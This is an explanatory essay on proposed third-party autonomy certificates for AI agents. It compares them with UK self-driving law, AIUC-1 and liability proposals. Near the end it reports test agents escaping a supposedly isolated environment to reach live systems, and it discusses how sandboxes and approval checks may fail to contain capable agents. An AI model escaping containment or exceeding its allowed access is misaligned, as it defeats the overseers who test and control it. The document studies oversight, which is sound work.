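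The biggest gap in a list of actions is the plan. The list shows whether the agent may send an email, but not who decided to send one or whether the agent asks what the user wants before it starts. Those details distinguish L2, L3 and L4, and Claude Code users sent back far more plans than commands. A useful description would probably need to cover both planning and permissions, for example: "The agent plans and asks for your preferences. It reads files freely, asks before it sends or spends anything, and can't delete." A buyer would learn more from that than from "L3" or a table of permissions alone.

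## Autonomy certificates and whether a level can be certified

A description such as "asks before it spends anything" helps a buyer only if it is true, and usually only the developer vouches for it. Feng and colleagues want an outside body to check such claims, and propose autonomy certificates that would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The idea has legal precedents, and some similar schemes are on the market, but a certificate must also remain accurate after testing ends.

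### What the certificate covers

An autonomy certificate is a digital document that a third party issues to an agent's developer. It states the agent's maximum autonomy level for a given technical specification (its model, prompts and tools) and operating environment. A coding agent might have a certificate for L4 in a test project but none for a company's live systems. The SAE standard similarly ties a car's level to stated driving conditions. The certificate is part of the agent's metadata, so other developers and agents can look it up.

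Because the certificate sets a ceiling, an agent can involve its user more than the level requires without breaching it. An L5 certificate wouldn't limit the agent's autonomy, since L5 is the highest level, but it could still record where the agent may run.

### Issue, refusal and renewal

Feng and colleagues modelled the certificate application on safety cases, which developers write to argue that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. A safety case sets out the objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope in which they hold. An autonomy case has the same parts but argues that the agent behaves at a given autonomy level and no higher.

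Suppose a developer wants an L4 certificate for an agent that pays invoices. One objective might be that the agent never pays anyone without a person's approval. The developer could argue that the payment tool rejects any request without an approval code, and offer the tool's code and test logs as evidence. The scope might be one company's payment system.

The procedure would then run as follows:

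1. The developer chooses a level to claim, perhaps with the help of an assisted evaluation.
2. It sends the issuer the autonomy case and gives it access to a working agent, deployed privately for testing.
3. The issuer runs its own private tests to check that the agent meets the objectives in the case.
4. If the agent passes, the issuer grants a certificate for the claimed level. If it fails, the issuer tells the developer and asks for an updated agent, an updated case, or both.
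5. If the agent's specification or environment changes, the certificate may no longer be valid, and the developer has to repeat the procedure. The issuer can move faster when the update is minor.

Feng and colleagues give two examples of changes that matter. Giving an agent a new tool that can alter a database creates more occasions for it to seek approval. Moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard may create new tasks that the user and agent could divide between them.

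"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" suggests that a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company could issue autonomy certificates. It doesn't discuss who would pay for the tests, or what would stop a developer from going to a more lenient issuer after another refuses it a certificate.

### What private tests can prove

The claim that an agent behaves at a level "and no higher" covers everything the agent might do, but testers see only a sample. Suppose an issuer gives an L4 agent *n* occasions on which it should ask for approval, and it asks every time. With 95% confidence, the highest rate at which it could still fail to ask is

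$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 perfect tests, the agent could still fail to ask for approval up to 1% of the time. If it made 20,000 payments a year, as many as 200 could go out unapproved. The figures are invented, and the formula assumes that the tests resemble the agent's real work, which is optimistic for an agent with open-ended tasks.

The payment tool that rejects requests without an approval code avoids most of this problem. An issuer can inspect the tool's code, try to bypass the check, and be fairly confident of the result whichever model the agent uses. The issuer could check an L2 user's ability to take over in much the same way. But an L3 agent has to judge when to consult its user, so the issuer would have to rely on sampling the agent's behavior. An L3 certificate would therefore be weaker evidence than an L4 certificate for an agent whose approvals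 are enforced by software.

This also limits how much an autonomy case can add to a safety case. Feng and colleagues suggest that an L3 autonomy case could support the claim that an agent is safe in some high-stakes settings because it will consult its user before acting. That argument needs evidence that the agent asks at the right times and that the user gives good answers. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, which is a reason not to assume that users will answer well.

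### Three proposed uses

Feng and colleagues expect certificates to help with risk assessment, safety frameworks and systems made of several agents.

Developers could use an agent's level to decide what to test in a risk assessment. They might test long-term planning more rigorously in L4 and L5 agents, and test how L2 and L3 agents decide when to ask for feedback. This is sensible, but developers can do it without a certificate. In the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, for instance, an organisation's own assessor chooses the level. An outside certificate is more useful to people who didn't build the agent, such as auditors or customers.

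The second use is in safety frameworks, where AI companies set out which capabilities call for stronger precautions. Feng and colleagues criticise Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks for treating success at a task as all or nothing, which overlooks agents that could succeed with a little help from a user. Assisted evaluation would identify these agents, but a certificate that reported only "L4" would not, so researchers would need the test records behind it.

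Certificates are most useful when developers combine agents from different companies. A developer who can't inspect another company's agent could at least learn whether it expects instructions, works alongside its user or never responds to them. However, a certificate that gives only a maximum level is an awkward way to provide this information. An agent certified at L4 may also act like an L1 agent and wait for orders, so the developer would need to know its usual level too.

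### How Britain authorises self-driving vehicles

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* does something similar for vehicles. It lets the Secretary of State, a government minister, authorise a single vehicle or a whole type that satisfies the "self-driving test". To pass, a vehicle must have a feature designed to let it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately.

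This definition, like the five user roles, depends partly on what a person has to do. But the test also requires the vehicle to drive well, while an autonomy certificate would cover only how an agent involves its user. An agent that did terrible work could still earn an L4 certificate if it reliably asked for approval, and buyers might mistake the certificate for an endorsement of its work.

For each self-driving feature, the authorisation has to state how people switch it on and off, where and in what circumstances it passes the test, and whether it needs a "user-in-charge". A car could therefore have a motorway feature that needs a user-in-charge and a car park feature that doesn't. This avoids forcing one level onto a system that works in several ways.

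| | UK authorisation | Proposed autonomy certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | The Secretary of State | A government agency, nonprofit or company |
| What it covers | A vehicle or type, feature by feature | An agent with a given model, prompts, tools and environment |
| What the product must show | That it drives itself safely and legally | That it stays at or below a level |
| Who is responsible afterwards | A designated "authorised self-driving entity" | Feng and colleagues name nobody |
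| What can end it | The minister can suspend or withdraw it, for example after a traffic infraction | A change to the agent or its environment |
| Where people can find it | A public register | The agent's metadata |

The certificate's main omission is a response to bad behaviour. The minister can suspend an authorisation on suspicion alone while investigating. Feng and colleagues describe how an update can invalidate a certificate, but not what an issuer should do if an unchanged agent starts deleting files without asking.

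The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also attaches legal consequences to the person's role. The user-in-charge is someone in the vehicle who is in a position to control it while the feature is on, but isn't controlling it. That person doesn't commit an offence if the vehicle drives badly, but they can lose this protection if the vehicle asks them to take over and they don't do so within a set period.

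When an authorisation relies on requests for the user-in-charge to take control of the vehicle, the minister must set rules for those requests. Anyone who could legally be the user-in-charge, including someone with a disability, must be able to perceive the request. They must have enough time to prepare and take control, and the vehicle must cope safely if they don't. The L4 role has no such conditions for approval prompts. A certificate issuer could usefully add them by checking that a user has time to read a prompt and that the agent acts safely if nobody answers.

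Nobody knows yet how well the system works, because the minister can't authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect. In September 2026, Maílis Carrilho reported on the comparison site Net Zero Compare that the government was aiming for full implementation in 2027.

### From vehicles to liability for agents

Before Feng and colleagues published their scale, Smakman, Soder and colleagues drew on the same law to suggest who should pay when an agent causes harm. They made the suggestion in *Levels of Autonomy*, a paper for a 2024 machine-learning workshop, and published a fuller version in 2025 as Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification*.

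Smakman and colleagues start from negligence, the legal idea that people who fail to take reasonable care are liable for harm they could have foreseen. With an agent, it can be hard to tell who failed, because several companies may have built parts of it, its behaviour is difficult to predict, and a bad result could come from a vague request or from a poor interpretation of a clear one. Smakman and colleagues argue that liability should depend on control, with developers bearing more of it as users become less able to direct the agent.

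The scale has five levels, based on how broad the agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and what it can reach. Users would carry most of the liability at the lowest levels, and developers would carry more of it at the highest. Liability at level 3 is unclear. Interface's summary puts it with level 4, where responsibility begins to move to developers, but the main text groups it with levels 1 and 2, where the user is liable. This matters because many disputes would probably involve agents in the middle of the scale.

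The main text also gets the vehicle law backwards at one point. It treats users as liable when they are "in charge" of a vehicle, and infers that users more clearly in charge of an agent should be liable too. But the law protects the user-in-charge from liability for the vehicle's driving, as the paper correctly explains earlier. The general principle still holds, because a person who is actually driving remains responsible for how they drive.

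Smakman and colleagues acknowledge a bigger difference, which is that no authority approves agents before people use them, so users have to take more care in choosing one. They also worry that if users' liability fell with their control, people would carelessly deploy the most autonomous agents and expect developers to pay for the damage. They want both users and developers to keep some liability.

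Autonomy certificates could give a court evidence of what control a user had. But tying liability to levels would give developers a reason to aim for low levels. Smakman and colleagues welcome this because they expect developers to add real controls, such as approval for financial transactions. But a developer could also add prompts that nobody reads and then blame whoever clicked "approve". To prevent this, the court would have to ask whether the prompts gave users a realistic chance to stop the harm, which an L4 label doesn't show.

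### What exists in 2026

The closest commercial equivalent is AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents published by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, accredited outside auditors assess the agent's controls, AIUC runs recurring technical tests, and AIUC issues the certificate after reviewing the results. The British standards body BSI is one of the auditors, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

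Companies have already earned these certificates. Aguardic (2026), a vendor in the field, reported in March that UiPath, which sells automation software, was the first enterprise platform to get one.

AIUC-1 doesn't certify a level of autonomy. For example, to stop an agent making unauthorised refunds, a company can restrict the agent's tools, limit the size of transactions and keep records of the agent's actions. Human approval is a supplemental control that the company can choose to add. In principle, a certified agent could ask for approval before every refund or never ask.

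AIUC-1 also raises the question of who should issue certificates. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes a concern that one company writes the standard, grants the certificate and has a stake in the related insurance. An insurer has a reason to be strict, because it loses money when a certified agent causes damage, but it also gains from selling more certificates. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers could create false confidence across many institutions.

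Governments have mostly worked on who may check AI and what organisations should do, not on grading autonomy. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI is voluntary guidance and involves no certificate. A UC Berkeley risk profile, as described in PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight*, calls for governance that scales with an agent's degree of agency, but it is also guidance.

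Other proposals define levels without a certificate. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, sketched six levels for the Cloud Security Alliance, the industry body he heads. At level 1 a person approves each action, at level 2 they approve a whole plan, and at level 3 the agent acts alone within set boundaries. At level 4 people watch for anomalies, and at level 5 the agent sets its own goals, which Reavis thinks is unsuitable for businesses today. He suggests that a business owner could authorise a level 1 agent, while a level 4 agent would need executives to accept the risk in writing and might need weekly reviews.

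Reavis leaves open how to audit an autonomy level and whether one system should have a single level. An issuer would have to answer both questions first. None of these schemes certifies a level of autonomy, and it isn't clear whether any other body has done so.

### When users change the settings

L4 users decide in advance which actions need approval, so the agent's behaviour depends on a list that the certificate's issuer hasn't seen. Users can also turn off approval prompts in products like Claude Code, where most users have given up at least some approvals.

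An issuer could certify the product at its loosest setting. The certificate would correctly give the product's maximum autonomy, but a company that kept every approval on would learn little from it. If the issuer certified the default setting, a user could make the certificate inaccurate by changing that setting with one click. Feng and colleagues don't say which they intend, and their list of technical specifications (model, prompts and tools) doesn't mention settings.

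Under the vehicle law, a user-in-charge loses protection if they deliberately interfere with the equipment so that the self-driving feature runs outside its authorised conditions, or know that someone else has done so. But an agent's user who chooses "don't ask again" from a menu hasn't tampered with anything, because the developer provided the option.

Locking the settings would be more reliable. According to UiPath's release notes, *Versionshinweise zu Automation Ops* (2026), administrators can now block staff from creating or publishing agents that have no human approval points. A certificate could rely on such a policy only for a customer that had switched it on. The issuer would be certifying that customer's setup, so a product with 500 business customers might need hundreds of certificates.

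AIUC similarly argues that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a particular bank has configured an agent properly, and it recommends that banks reassess an agent when its approval thresholds or autonomy change.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines levels that might suit this approach better, because they restrict what an agent may do on its own and are separate from its permission to take part in an action. At A2 the agent needs a person's approval before any consequential action, at A3 it can act alone within fixed bounds, and at A4 it can also delegate to other agents. If software enforced such levels while the agent ran, it could log every change of level, and a customer could see the current level instead of relying on the one from the day of the test. The levels aren't meant to be universal, and they don't distinguish the consultant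 role from the approver role.

### When the developer updates the agent

If a developer changes its agent's model, prompts or tools 22 times a year, and each change requires a three-week renewal, testing would take 66 weeks a year. These numbers are invented, but three weeks is less than the roughly four to ten weeks it takes to get an AIUC-1 certificate, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*.

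The issuer could test several versions at once, but the developer would often have replaced a version before its certificate arrived. The faster procedure for minor updates would help more. If 18 of the 22 changes were minor and took two working days each, and the other four took three weeks each, the total would fall to about 19 weeks. Someone would have to decide which changes were minor, though. The developer would want most of them to count as minor, but even a small change to a prompt can affect when an agent asks for permission.

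AIUC recommends checking only the controls that a change affects, if the institution can show that the others are unaffected. Its list of triggers for a check includes new model versions, prompts, tools and permissions, so nearly all of the 22 would count. Showing that the other controls are unaffected is easy if software enforces the approvals, because the payment tool still rejects requests without a code after a model upgrade. It is much harder if the agent decides when to ask, because a new model could decide differently in any situation.

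The vehicle law allows an authorisation to cover a whole type of vehicle, if the minister describes the type so that the assessment applies equally to every vehicle in it. An issuer could similarly certify a range of versions of an agent. For example, the certificate might allow any model but no change to the payment tool. This would work best for the parts of a level that software enforces.

Certificates could also last for a fixed time. An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, with tests at least every three months, according to Fin. A fixed term is much cheaper than renewing after every change, but if a developer replaced the model just after a test, customers could use the new version for nearly three months before it was tested. That may be acceptable for a marketing assistant, but if the agent makes payments, a customer would probably want a check before the new model went live.

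Some developers may not know when to renew a certificate, because they often rent the model behind their agent from another company, which can change it unexpectedly. Customers are even less likely to notice a change. The vehicle law protects people who couldn't reasonably have known that an authorisation had changed, and it requires the minister to set rules that make such cases less likely. An issuer of autonomy certificates would need a similar way to warn people, since an outdated certificate in an agent's metadata looks the same as a valid one.

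### L5 agents in closed environments

Feng and colleagues make an exception for L5 agents in closed environments, but it holds only if the environment really is closed. In August 2026, OpenAI and METR reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents under test had reached Hugging Face's live systems in July.

The incident shows that even a leading AI company's description of an environment as isolated isn't enough, so the issuer would have to verify the isolation.

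The private tests that Feng and colleagues propose wouldn't verify this, because they examine how an agent deals with its user, and an L5 agent doesn't deal with its user. The issuer would instead need security experts to find out what the agent could reach, which is a question about agency. Nearly all the value of an L5 certificate would therefore come from its description of the environment.

The result would also depend on the model, because a sandbox that contains a weak model might not contain a stronger one that is better at finding security holes. The issuer therefore couldn't approve an environment once and let developers put any agent in it. Developers can still choose the level independently of capability, as Feng and colleagues argue, but whether L5 is acceptable in a given sandbox depends on the agent's capability.

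The same risk applies during certification, because the issuer has to run agents privately to test them. To test whether an agent would ask before doing something dangerous, the issuer would need to give it the chance to act without asking, in an environment secure enough to prevent damage. A small nonprofit might struggle to provide that for the most capable agents. If the developer hosted the test instead, the issuer would be relying on the containment it was supposed to check.
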